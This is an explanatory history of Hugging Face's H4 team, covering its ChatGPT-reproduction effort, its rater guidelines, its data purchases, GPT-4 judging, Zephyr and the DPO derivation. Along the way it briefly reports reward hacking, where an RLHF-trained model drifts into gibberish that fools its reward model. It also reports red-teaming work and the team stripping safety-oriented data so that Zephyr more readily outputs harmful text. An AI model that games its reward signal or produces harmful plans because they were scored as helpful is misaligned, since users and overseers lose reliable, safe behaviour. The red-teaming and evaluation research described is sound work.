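# The Hugging Face H4 Team: Founding, Name and Mission

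## How Hugging Face formed the H4 team after ChatGPT

H4 was a small research team at Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly shared AI models. The name stood for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy". The team formed in early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, to reproduce the training behind ChatGPT and publish the method. Members used "recipe" to mean a complete training procedure, with the code, data and settings other people needed to repeat it. They used "alignment", a word also common in debates about AI risk, to mean training a language model to behave as people want, chiefly to follow instructions well.

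Hugging Face began as a chatbot company for teenagers. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who became a central member of H4, described how it changed in SuperDataScience's *NLP with Transformers, feat. Hugging Face's Lewis Tunstall* (2023). When Google released BERT, an early and influential language model, co-founder Thomas Wolf and his colleague Victor Sanh quickly rewrote it for PyTorch, a programming framework they preferred to Google's. Their version became very popular and grew into Transformers, a free library for running and training such models. Researchers at the time often shared models as Google Drive links, so the company added the Hub, a website where anyone can post a model and, later, a dataset. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the "App Store" for Robots*, Wolf credits the company's switch from games to open source to GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, which came out shortly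 before BERT.

On either account, the business depended on other people's models. In an interview with the podcast Learning from Machine Learning around autumn 2023, Tunstall said Hugging Face was "not really the ones training the models per se" but the platform in the middle. Reproducing ChatGPT would require a different kind of work.

### The method to reproduce

The best public guide was *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper about InstructGPT, ChatGPT's precursor. It set out three training steps that most later efforts copied.

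The steps start from a base model, in OpenAI's case GPT-3, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, pointed out in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from doing what a user wants. Given one of the paper's sample requests, "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", a base model could plausibly continue the text with five ideas, another request of the same sort, or the rest of somebody's forum post.

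The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, whom they called labelers. A labeler who received the career request would write a good answer with five actual suggestions. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 requests of this kind and their answers, so that the labeler's words became more probable after the request. The model is still predicting text at this stage, but now the text consists of good answers. It cannot learn from a single demonstration which of two passable answers people would prefer.

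For that the researchers needed preference data, which records which answers people judged better. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the career request, between four and nine of them, and a labeler ranks the lot. One answer might list five concrete steps, while another says "stay positive" in five different ways. Ranking is efficient, because nine answers yield 36 pairs to learn from. With rankings for about 33,000 requests, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a language model that they altered to put out a single score instead of text. For a request x, where the labeler preferred answer A to answer B, the training minimizes

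loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the concrete answer scores 1.5 and the vague one −0.5, the gap of 2 corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that a labeler would pick the concrete answer. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which limits how accurate such predictions can be.

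In the last step the career request returns with no labeler present. The model writes a fresh answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 requests here, none of which needed a human label. PPO limits how far any one update can move the model. The researchers added a separate restraint by subtracting a penalty from the score, so that the model trains on

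reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to its answer y, π₀ is the probability that the SFT model gives to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the SFT model would almost never have written loses reward. The need for this is practical. As Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explains, an unrestrained model can drift into gibberish that happens to fool the reward model.

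Training a model in this way to produce answers that a reward model scores highly is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It worked very well for OpenAI, whose labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, which must have encouraged anyone hoping to do the same on a smaller budget. But according to the paper, the method served the wishes of "a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and OpenAI's researchers, so anyone who wanted to repeat the work needed a similar group or data from one.

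### Research at Hugging Face before ChatGPT

None of this was a priority at Hugging Face in 2022. Douwe Kiela, who came from Facebook's AI research lab, joined that January as director of research, with a mandate to build what he called a world-class lab. He described his plans that April in Stanford's *Podcast episode* (2022). Research had about 25 to 30 people, in a company of roughly 130, and five large projects, none of them on RLHF. One was BigScience, an open collaboration to build a large language model. The others covered models that combine text and images, simulated environments, document retrieval, and AI ethics. An August interview, TWIML AI Podcast's *Multimodal, Multi-Lingual NLP at Hugging Face with John Bohannon & Douwe Kiela* (2022), again presented multimodal work as one of the "Grand Directions" of the research agenda.

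Nathan Lambert joined Hugging Face in May 2022. In *My path into AI*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, he recalls that Kiela recruited him to help build an "open-source DeepMind". The phrase described Kiela's ambition more than his plan. Kiela had told his Stanford hosts that the top-down style he associated with DeepMind and OpenAI "doesn't really work", and he wanted people to gather around projects that interested enough of them. Lambert tried several projects. One, on simulated environments for reinforcement learning, stalled because it needed a large engineering team that the company was not going to hire. He also contributed to Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generation, and did some research on responsible AI. By his own judgement, he did nothing of substantial impact until after ChatGPT.

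Hugging Face already had the beginnings of an RLHF tool in Transformer Reinforcement Learning (TRL), a library Leandro von Werra had written as a side project before he joined the company. He wanted to reimplement an OpenAI paper on training language models from human preferences. The paper's original code used a framework that "no one likes", Tunstall told Learning from Machine Learning. Von Werra's demonstration trained a model to write more positive film reviews. The library then lay dormant for about two years.

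Tunstall explained that hardly anyone believed in the idea. He had himself asked von Werra why anyone would bother with reinforcement learning, which he said was "horrible" and did not work. When von Werra joined Hugging Face, he told Wolf that the subject was important and that he wanted to focus on it, and Wolf also replied that reinforcement learning did not work. Tunstall was retelling von Werra's account of that conversation, so the wording may not be exact. But the skepticism is easy to believe, since Hugging Face's own introduction to RLHF says people had long thought it impossible to train a language model with reinforcement learning, for both engineering and algorithmic reasons.

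Meanwhile, outsiders had developed von Werra's code further than his employer had. A group called CarperAI had copied TRL and expanded the copy into TRLX, which could handle models of 33 billion parameters. The same introduction, from December 2022, reports heavy further development on TRLX and another rival library, but doesn't mention any on TRL.

### What changed in December 2022

Lambert wrote the introduction to RLHF in about a week and published it on December 9, nine days after ChatGPT appeared, with von Werra, Louis Castricato and Alex Havrilla as co-authors. A public lecture followed on December 13. Before that week, Lambert had heard of RLHF but had never implemented it or read a full paper on it, and he was struck by the lack of a good blog post on the subject. His post was among the top search results for the term for years afterwards.

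Parts of the post describe obstacles that H4 would soon meet. Only one large preference dataset for a general language model was publicly available, and it came from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. A typical reward model needed roughly 50,000 comparisons, which would cost more than most academic labs could afford. Written demonstrations cost even more, because good ones often required hiring part-time staff. Even expensive data would be noisy, because people disagree about which answer is better.

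Tunstall remembers that "the whole open source community" was suddenly asking how to do what OpenAI had done, and that TRL's popularity exploded. Developers at Hugging Face returned to the library and added methods that train only a small set of extra parameters, which saves memory. They also worked on spreading the training of very large models over many processors. By January or February 2023, the company was also planning what human data to acquire. Lambert later wrote that he and his colleagues "fumbled through some human data contracts".

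Kiela had left by then. The Org's profile *Douwe Kiela* lists him at Hugging Face from January to December 2022 and at his own company, Contextual AI, from January 2023. Those dates fit the last post Hugging Face lists for him, *We are hiring interns!* (2022), which appeared on November 29, the day before ChatGPT's release. By the following June, Newcomer (2023) was calling him Hugging Face's former head of research in *Former Facebook Research Scientists Raise $20 Million Seed Round*. So although Kiela brought Lambert in, H4 grew out of a neglected side project and a blog post, not the lab Kiela had described in April. It formed as he was leaving or just after he left.

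### Who belonged to the team

Lambert came to RLHF from reinforcement learning, and still thought of himself as an "RL person" when he wrote his introduction to RLHF. He had started his doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 with a background in physics and electrical engineering, and two prominent AI professors there politely turned him down. He got into AI research through a project on learning for tiny robots, then through internships at Facebook's AI lab and DeepMind. He finished his doctorate without a paper at any of the three leading AI conferences, and Hugging Face was the only company to offer him a research job.

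Tunstall played in an Australian punk band, went to night school to learn the mathematics he had missed, and became a theoretical physicist, first in Adelaide and then in Bern. He decided to change fields when a friend's hundred lines of machine-learning code distinguished a particle signal from background noise better than methods physicists had developed over years. He was about 28 when he began to program seriously. Later he and von Werra decided to write a book about transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, largely to learn how they worked. They emailed Wolf, not expecting a reply, and he became their co-author. Tunstall and von Werra joined Hugging Face when it raised money to expand.

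Edward Beeching built the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models. In Humans of AI's *Inside Hugging Face with Lewis Tunstall*, recorded in November 2023, Tunstall described it as one of the most visited pages on the Hub. He had worked on a similar evaluation service a year earlier with much less success, and attributed the difference to timing. Nazneen Rajani, a researcher, is the other person usually counted in the early group.

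A longer list appears on the paper about Zephyr, the chat model that became the team's best-known result. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, sign themselves "The H4 (Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy) Team", and there are fourteen of them:

- Tunstall and Beeching, whom the paper credits with equal contributions
- Lambert and Rajani
- Kashif Rasul, Younes Belkada, Shengyi Huang and von Werra
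- Clémentine Fourrier, Nathan Habib, Nathan Sarrazin and Omar Sanseviero
- Alexander Rush and Wolf

The Zephyr paper's author list does not establish who the first members of H4 were. The paper appeared in October 2023 and gives no joining dates. The list is not a roster for that month either, since Lambert, the third author, says that his colleagues trained the final Zephyr model after he had left, on infrastructure he had helped to build. People could also be listed for work on a library or a leaderboard that served the whole company. Lambert's post places him and von Werra at the start of the company's RLHF work in December 2022, but it does not establish that they were the first members of H4.

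### Small groups without managers

Wolf is the last author on the Zephyr paper, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. He is a co-founder of Hugging Face and its Chief Science Officer, the title Sequoia Capital used when it interviewed him in 2025. There is little sign that he directed H4 day to day, which would have been unusual given the company's structure. Tunstall told Humans of AI that research, like the company's other branches, was made up of very autonomous teams of two to four people, "without the concept of managers". Each team decided what would be most useful to the outside community. Hugging Face had grown from about 30 people when he joined to nearly 200, and he thought keeping teams small had preserved its culture.

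Two groups divided the RLHF work in 2023. One built TRL, and the other ran experiments to find recipes that trained reliably. Tunstall took part in both. The division made sense because users of a correct library could still have to guess at the settings, and PPO was notoriously sensitive to them.

Most of this happened remotely. The company had been remote from the start, and Tunstall, who lived in Switzerland, often had not met his teammates in person. Kiela had worried about remote work in 2022. He opened a small office in Palo Alto as an experiment because he found it hard to recreate over video calls the chance conversations that lead to new ideas.

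Lambert found the arrangement harder than Tunstall did. Looking back in 2025, he called the work effective and, for some months, a lot of fun. Then the nine-hour time difference and some minor cultural differences wore him down, and he felt that the other engineers were contributing more than he was. He also wrote, "Our team was too small". He believed the group could have multiplied its impact with more technical staff and "the correct manager(s)", although he acknowledged that growth carries risks. Training models involves many small, exacting tasks, and in his view even a few more people can make a great difference.

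That directly challenges the structure Tunstall admired. Zephyr is only a partial rebuttal, because it shows that a small group could produce an influential result but not how much more a larger group would have done. In early 2025, Hugging Face's science page still described research teams of typically fewer than four people, who by then shared a cluster of 768 Nvidia H100 processors.

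## What "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy" meant in practice

The first three words of the team's name came from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words because the three are "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what people want from such a system, but warned that all three are ambiguous.

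For Askell and colleagues, a helpful assistant clearly attempts any task that isn't harmful, as concisely as it can, and asks for the details it lacks. Ideally it also redirects misguided requests. If someone wants to build a website in assembly language, which is meant for programming close to the hardware, it might suggest another approach. An honest assistant gives accurate information and doesn't overstate its confidence. For example, claims it makes with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. It is also honest about its own abilities, so it shouldn't imitate an honest expert while implying that it can, say, book a flight. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with sensitive advice. Because ideas of harm vary between cultures and situations, they held whoever deploys a model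 responsible for how alignment is defined.

These aims can conflict even when the assistant serves only one person, since an honest answer may hurt that person's feelings. Askell and colleagues thought such conflicts might be superficial, because all three aims arguably amount to serving the person's interests. Conflicts between people are harder to resolve. If someone wants help with a bomb to use against others, the assistant cannot help that person without harming the others, however well it understands everyone's interests. Developers therefore have to know whom they are aligning a model with and accept that it will not be fully aligned with everyone.

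"Huggy" was a play on the company's name and had no technical meaning. Nazneen Rajani explained in *Recipe for Training Helpful Chatbots*, her autumn 2023 lecture for Stanford's CS25, that the word was there because this was Hugging Face's chatbot. The team's Hugging Face page puts a hugging-face emoji after it. Anthropic's researchers had considered a more serious fourth H, "handleable", for an assistant that always responds to human feedback and carries out instructions as people intended them. They compared it to corrigibility, the AI safety term for a system's openness to correction. They thought it was a good candidate but kept to three.

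### From three words to rating instructions

The words could shape a model mainly through the people who compared its answers, so those people needed instructions for when the aims conflicted. OpenAI had published such instructions. Ouyang and colleagues, whose InstructGPT method H4 was trying to reproduce, used a framework similar to Anthropic's but measured truthfulness instead of honesty, because nobody could look inside a model to compare its answers with its beliefs.

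Their published guidelines told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness for most tasks. Raters could still prefer an answer that was much more helpful if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, raters were to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

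Rajani told Stanford CS25 that H4 put helpfulness ahead of honesty and harmlessness. "We weren't even focusing on harmlessness", she said, because the team wanted its models to reach a certain level of capability first.

The order makes no difference on most requests, but it does on a request for help planning a bank robbery, which Anthropic gives as an example of a harmful goal in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Suppose one model writes a competent plan, while another declines and suggests legal ways to raise money. A rater who puts helpfulness first chooses the plan, since it does what the user asked. A rater following OpenAI's guidelines chooses the refusal. The plan is much more helpful to the user, but it is also far more harmful, so the exception doesn't apply. If many raters chose the plan, RLHF would make the chatbot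 more likely to write such plans.

Rajani presented H4's order of priorities as the reverse of OpenAI's, but the guidelines she showed were for OpenAI's final evaluations. While Ouyang and colleagues were collecting training data, they too told labelers to put helpfulness first. A different order would have required deciding when a model should refuse, which they left to future work. They expected the right level of refusal to differ between applications, and worried that a model might learn to refuse innocent requests. For the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because these were "what we really care about".

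H4's training order matched OpenAI's, but their evaluations differed. OpenAI checked after training for harm that its training order might have let through. Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?* describes a human evaluation of open models that the company ran with the data firm Scale AI, in which annotators rated answers for helpfulness and truthfulness but not for harm.

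OpenAI did not settle the conflict with one set of guidelines. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, still listed empowering users and preventing serious harm as goals that can conflict. By then, OpenAI addressed such conflicts with a "clearly defined chain of command", an order of precedence for the instructions a model receives.

### What H4 asked its raters

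H4 did not consistently ask raters to consider honesty. In an early pilot, it used a template from Anthropic to ask for the "most helpful and honest response". In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, last updated on June 8, Lambert (2023) asked only which response was more helpful, defined as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". He suggested some light research for raters who didn't know the topic, but did not mention honesty or harmlessness.

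That wording makes ratings less predictable even for the bank robbery question. Lambert asked raters which response they would prefer to get from the chatbot, and a rater with no plans to rob a bank might well prefer the refusal. Without a rule about harm, the rating depends on whether the rater imagines being the user who asked.

Honesty still played a part. Rajani said that when the team chose tasks for its preference data, it favored factual questions, where a correct answer is easier to recognize than in brainstorming or creative writing. But raters can only penalize errors they notice, and a confident wrong answer can easily seem more useful than a correct one.

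In Hugging Face's *scale pm pilot*, a set of trial ratings, a user whose cat is having a medical emergency asks for a veterinarian who is open all night. One model replied, "Oh, I can certainly help you with that", and promised to look up the nearest one. Another offered to try but "can't promise anything", then ran on into an invented line from the user. Neither model could look anything up, so the hedged reply was closer to the truth. Two of the three raters nevertheless seem to have preferred the promise. (The dataset doesn't explain its letter codes, but in other rows an A generally goes with a better first answer.)

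In the June instructions, Lambert warned raters about answers that merely announce that the model can do the task and answers that turn into an imaginary conversation. These warnings would have counted against both replies. The first would have covered the false promise to the cat's owner without mentioning honesty, but neither gave raters a reason to mark down a fluent, complete answer that was false.

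### Red-teaming and warnings on test releases

The team did some work on safety. In early 2023 Rajani published *Red-Teaming Large Language Models*, a post about probing models for harmful behavior by writing prompts likely to trigger it. A Chinese translation, innovation64's *Upload red-teaming-cn.md*, lists Lambert and Tunstall as her co-authors. Rajani later described the post as a call for people to build a shared red-teaming dataset together.

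The only open red-teaming dataset Rajani knew of was Anthropic's. Its researchers had released 38,961 attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and the harmful outputs they found ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical answers. Rajani also wanted examples of other dangers, including made-up facts, plagiarism, manipulation and leaks of personal information such as credit card numbers.

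A collection like that could also teach people how to attack models. When this came up at Stanford CS25, Rajani said the team would test and secure its own models first. Although the team was devoted to open release, it would not publish the prompts immediately if they defeated many powerful models.

The post's effect is hard to measure. Rajani said that it partly led to a public red-teaming challenge at DEF CON, a hacker conference. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Hugging Face and DEFCON 31 (August 2023) on Red Teaming ChatGPT* links the company to the event, but doesn't show that the post led to it. In her autumn lecture, Rajani still described the gap she had written about, with one open dataset and no public leaderboard for red-teaming.

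The team also adjusted the interface of its "beta" releases to warn that the model "can and will output harmful text", Lambert wrote in his 2023 Interconnects essay *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*. He doubted that this was enough. The warning also reached only people who used that interface, and anyone could download an open model and run it elsewhere.

Lambert also wrote that the team would hold back a model that was not capable enough, but had not thought deeply about the fact that "we still prioritize capabilities over safety", even at a company known for its interest in ethics. He thought this probably reflected the wishes of the open-source developers Hugging Face served, who in his view cared less about preventing harm than companies did. He asked, "At what point is not releasing the models the correct value-informed approach?" He gave no threshold,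 but suggested that a better understanding of who might misuse a model would make such decisions clearer, and called that work "unsung".

### Whether weak models had to become useful first

Rajani would presumably answer this sort of criticism with the reason she gave for setting harmlessness aside, which was that the models were not yet good enough for it to matter. The pilot ratings partly support her. When a user asked what to cook for a vegan friend, one model suggested beef bourguignon. Another, asked for a Python function that sorts a list, answered only, "I can do that for you." Rajani and her teammates rated about 100 pairs of answers and barely agreed with one another, because they were often choosing arbitrarily between two bad answers. They could hardly have made fine judgments about harm under those conditions.

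There is also some evidence that weak models lose more ability than strong ones when they are made to behave well. Askell and colleagues gave models a long prompt of sample conversations with a helpful, polite assistant. Small models then did worse on tests of ability such as coding, while large ones did about as well as before. But that experiment used a prompt, while H4 was choosing training data.

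Anthropic's training results suggest otherwise. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which were still very helpful. Anthropic used its own models, so the weak open models of early 2023 might not have combined the two aims as well. Still, the finding suggests that making a model helpful first may also make it easier to misuse.

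Zephyr, released in October 2023, is the best test of the reply, because by then the models were no longer weak. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a chatbot's answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34, while a Meta Llama 2 chat model with ten times as many parameters scored 6.86. Zephyr was a useful chatbot, though still much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding.

Tunstall and colleagues still left safety for future work, calling it an important subject. They wrote that they were mainly concerned with helpfulness and had not considered whether the model produced harmful outputs or gave illegal advice. They now attributed this to the difficulty of producing suitable safety data by distillation (training on the outputs of stronger models), rather than to weak models.

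The team had also removed some of the caution in the data it did have. Its first version of Zephyr, trained on conversations generated by ChatGPT, would preface answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The researchers filtered out such responses. The phrase was true, and Anthropic had wanted an assistant to be honest about itself, but it didn't help answer the question. In Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* model card, the team reported that removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" had improved the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but had also left it likely to produce "problematic text" when a user asked for it.

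Honesty counted for more than harmlessness in Zephyr's preference data. GPT-4 had rated answers on criteria that included following instructions, honesty and helpfulness, and the team treated the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one. Honesty therefore raised an answer's average, although a less honest answer could still be preferred if it was helpful enough.

The "useful first" argument explains the team's choices in early 2023 much better than it explains Zephyr. One can defend the release on other grounds, since the team plainly disclosed the risk and far more capable models were already available. But Rajani had described putting usefulness first as temporary, and once the team had a capable model, it chose to make the model more helpful even though that made it somewhat less safe.

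### Two meanings of alignment

H4 used "alignment" mainly to mean following instructions well. People who worry about advanced AI often use the word more broadly, to mean keeping highly capable AI systems under control and true to human intentions, including systems that people can no longer easily check.

Askell and colleagues shared the concern that aligning extremely capable systems would be a qualitatively different task, but thought the best preparation was to make existing models helpful, honest and harmless. Success would give researchers aligned models to study and attack, and repeated failure would show them which problems were hardest.

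H4 worked on one part of that preparation, using examples and comparisons to teach a model what people want. It also tested whether its reward models had learned the right preferences. According to Rajani, the team built an internal test from open datasets because no public leaderboard for reward models existed. Such testing also matters for the broader problem, because a highly capable system could learn to exploit a faulty score. Rajani's red-teaming post covered another part of the preparation, finding dangerous behavior before users do.

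The team did not work on the problem of control. Askell and colleagues had cautioned that their three criteria were not designed for security, and that developers would also need protections for cases where alignment fails. They mentioned systems that reliably follow people's intended instructions, fail safely and visibly, make decisions people can inspect, and resist tampering. Of these, H4's instructions to raters covered only following requests. The team also did not study deception by capable models. Rajani told Stanford's CS25 class that she didn't think any open model could yet manipulate people, and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were studying deception and manipulation.

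## How the team tried to reproduce ChatGPT's training

H4 first planned to repeat OpenAI's method with an open model and newly bought human data. In a Stanford CS25 lecture on October 31, 2023, Rajani described the plan as taking a base model that others had released and recreating the "secret sauce of alignment" on top of it.

At the start of 2023 there was little open data for this kind of training, and language models had written most of what existed. H4 decided to pay people to write both the requests and the answers. The team expected, based on earlier papers, to need tens of thousands of examples, though it knew that the gains tend to shrink after the first few thousand good ones.

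### Buying data from people

OpenAI had published the mix of tasks in InstructGPT's data, in which free writing was the largest category. H4 copied this mix, except that it replaced an unexplained category called "other" with code, meaning debugging and questions about programs.

The team then ran pilots with three vendors: Surge, Scale AI and Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth. Rajani compared the length of their requests with InstructGPT's, counting in tokens (words or pieces of words). Scale's were very short. Amazon's averaged 54 tokens, but the longest ran to 1,036. Surge's averaged 104 with a maximum of 500, which looked less erratic, so H4 bought 10,000 demonstrations from Surge. (An automatic transcript of the lecture has "search" for Surge. MLOps Community's transcript of a data vendor's talk appears to make the same mistake in the company's web address.)

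Length was a weak basis for the choice because it doesn't show whether the answers are good. It also didn't produce a close match with OpenAI's data, since chat requests were among the shortest in H4's data and among the longest in OpenAI's. The team thought little about this difference until its test results came in. Surge's writers all worked in the United States because OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to prefer that. They were aged 19 to 62, and those with doctorates mainly handled subjects such as mathematics and coding.

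Preference data caused more trouble. For a pilot, H4 had its own models answer 300 requests and asked vendors' raters to compare the answers on a scale from 1 (the first is much better) to 8 (the second is much better). Rajani disagreed with most of the ratings and suspected poor work. But the team's members also disagreed with one another in their own trial ratings, which suggested another cause. Given two equally bad answers, one person might enter a 3, favoring the first, and another a 7, favoring the second. The team's ratings overlapped more with Scale's than with Surge's, but this is weak evidence that Scale's were better because the team's own ratings were inconsistent.

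H4 then bought 20,000 dialogues. At each turn, a rater wrote a message, received two answers from H4's model, marked the better one and continued the dialogue. One rater asked for an anniversary message to her husband, complained that it left out their eight years of marriage, and found the two revised versions almost equally good. Every week the vendor delivered its data and H4 trained the model on it, so that the raters could use what the team hoped was a better model the following week. After a week or two, Meta published Llama 2 along with a simpler four-point scale for rating how much better the chosen answer was, and H4 adopted the scale.

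Rajani put the cost of the dialogues and demonstrations at about half a million dollars, or just under $17 for each of the 30,000 items. The dialogues averaged four turns, so they contained about 80,000 comparisons, and counting each one separately lowers the average to about $5.60. Both averages combine dialogues with demonstrations, so the price of each kind can't be worked out from them. A mathematical solution by someone with a doctorate presumably cost more than a one-line classification.

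The averages also exclude the team's own time. Lambert wrote in his Interconnects essay that he and his colleagues had lost "many, many hours" to planning and negotiating data releases. He compared the vendors to a shop that sells you a sandwich and then tells you whether you may eat it.

### What the demonstrations achieved

The team fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the 10,000 demonstrations. It compared this model with models trained on two much smaller datasets: the 1,000 examples from LIMA, a Meta project on how little data a good chatbot needs, and the 500 longest examples from Open Assistant, a volunteer effort.

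Models trained on H4's data scored slightly higher than those trained on the smaller collections on three of the four academic tests in Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades 80 two-part conversations, the models trained on the smaller collections scored much higher. Rajani told Stanford's CS25 class that this surprised her.

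She first suspected length, because the prompts in the other two collections were about twice as long as H4's. So she kept the number of examples fixed and varied their length. Longer examples made a real difference only on TruthfulQA, and MT-Bench scores were slightly higher with shorter ones, so length did not explain the result.

She also trained models on increasingly large shares of the purchased demonstrations, starting with a tenth. The academic scores levelled off quickly and sometimes fell, and MT-Bench scores barely improved after about 4,000 examples. By these measures, more than half of the demonstrations were unnecessary. They may still have helped with unusual requests that such tests don't include, but H4 had no evidence that buying more would help.

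The reinforcement learning stage was slow too. Tunstall told Learning from Machine Learning that the team was running thousands of experiments to find settings that worked for the most popular open models. Rajani's lecture included no results for a chatbot trained with PPO on the purchased dialogues.

An earlier proof of concept, StackLLaMA, had shown how unpredictable preference training could be. The team had used reinforcement learning to train it on material from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. When someone asked it how to get rid of a llama on the lawn, it recommended a flamethrower. Tunstall and his colleagues suspected the model had learned this from advice about Dungeons & Dragons.

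### GPT-4 as a judge

Whether H4's demonstrations were really worse than LIMA's depends on how reliable GPT-4's grades are. The team had examined this in its study with Scale AI, in which people and GPT-4 compared four open chatbots' answers to the same 327 requests. Hugging Face reported that both ranked the chatbots in the same order, with Vicuna first and Dolly last. Their individual ratings agreed less closely, with a correlation of 0.60 for brainstorming but only 0.33 for code, perhaps because people were better at spotting errors.

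GPT-4 also had a strong bias toward the first answer, giving a rating of 1 far too often even though the team had randomized the order. When the researchers added a warning about this bias to the prompt, the ratings favored the second answer instead, and Vicuna fell from first place to third. Asking GPT-4 to score each answer separately reduced the problem considerably. MT-Bench also scores answers separately, so position bias probably doesn't explain H4's poor result there.

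The team then added answers by trained human writers as a fifth competitor, and GPT-4's ratings placed them fourth. One request asked for the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*. The human had written "Fiction", while the chatbot Koala wrote a paragraph that described the heroine, Fermina Daza, as one of two men in love "with her". GPT-4 rated Koala's answer better by the largest possible margin and described it as more accurate.

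Rajani called one likely cause "doping". Several open chatbots had been trained on the output of OpenAI's models, and GPT-4 tended to rate such text highly. It also tended to give higher scores to long and varied answers, so the two effects are hard to separate. Neither easily explains the MT-Bench result, because volunteers had written Open Assistant's examples and Rajani's own experiment had found no advantage for length. She said the question needed more work.

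Bavaresco (2025) found that AI judges match human ratings well on some tasks, such as judging whether a model followed instructions, but inconsistently on others, and recommended checking them against human judgments before each new use.

### Zephyr's switch to AI-written data

For Zephyr, the team stopped relying on its purchased data and turned to distillation. Tunstall and colleagues still trained on demonstrations and then on preferences, as OpenAI had, but used other models to generate both. They started from Mistral 7B, which they considered the best base model of its size.

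The demonstrations came from UltraChat, a dataset that Ding, Chen and colleagues built by having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other (*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, 2023). The copy playing the user tended to slip into acting like an assistant, so the researchers gave it prompts with various personalities. They later removed excessive thanks from the conversations. The resulting 1.47 million dialogues contained no human queries. In her lecture, Rajani instead described a person steering the conversations. H4 corrected faulty capitalization, filtered out unhelpful answers and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

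H4 took its preference data from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which collected 63,967 requests and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and explained its scores. H4 paired the top-rated answer with one of the other three, chosen at random. Always using the worst answer would have made the comparisons easier and less varied.

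A few months after documenting GPT-4's faults as a judge, H4 used GPT-4's judgments as training data. Cui and colleagues had taken precautions, including detailed criteria and separate scores for each quality, but these wouldn't necessarily remove a bias toward long answers or text like GPT-4's own.

### How DPO works

With PPO, H4 would have had to train a reward model and then have Zephyr write new answers for that model to score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a method that avoided both steps.

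They began with the same penalized reward that RLHF maximizes. For any reward r, the model that does this perfectly has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

As before, π₀ stands for the SFT model and β for the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. The ideal model is therefore the SFT model with good answers made more probable and bad ones less so. Solving for the reward gives

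r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is very expensive to estimate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But a reward model learns only from the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels. For a request x where answer A beat answer B, this leaves the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − β · log( π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ) )

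π is the model being trained. It starts as a copy of the SFT model π₀, which stays fixed. As in the reward model's loss, σ turns a number into a probability, and the logarithms are natural. Zephyr's β was 0.1.

For the earlier request for ideas about regaining enthusiasm for a career, answer A lists concrete steps and answer B is vague. Before training, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If each answer has 100 tokens, and training makes every token of A about 10.5% more probable and every token of B about 9.5% less probable, the changes add up to logarithms of 10 and −10. The loss becomes −log σ(0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10) = −log σ(2), or about 0.13. Since σ(2) is 0.88, the model now implies an 88% chance that a rater would choose A, the same chance the reward model gave in the earlier example.

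Pairs that the model orders wrongly influence training most. In this example, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.12 as the model learns that pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause a model's output to degenerate.

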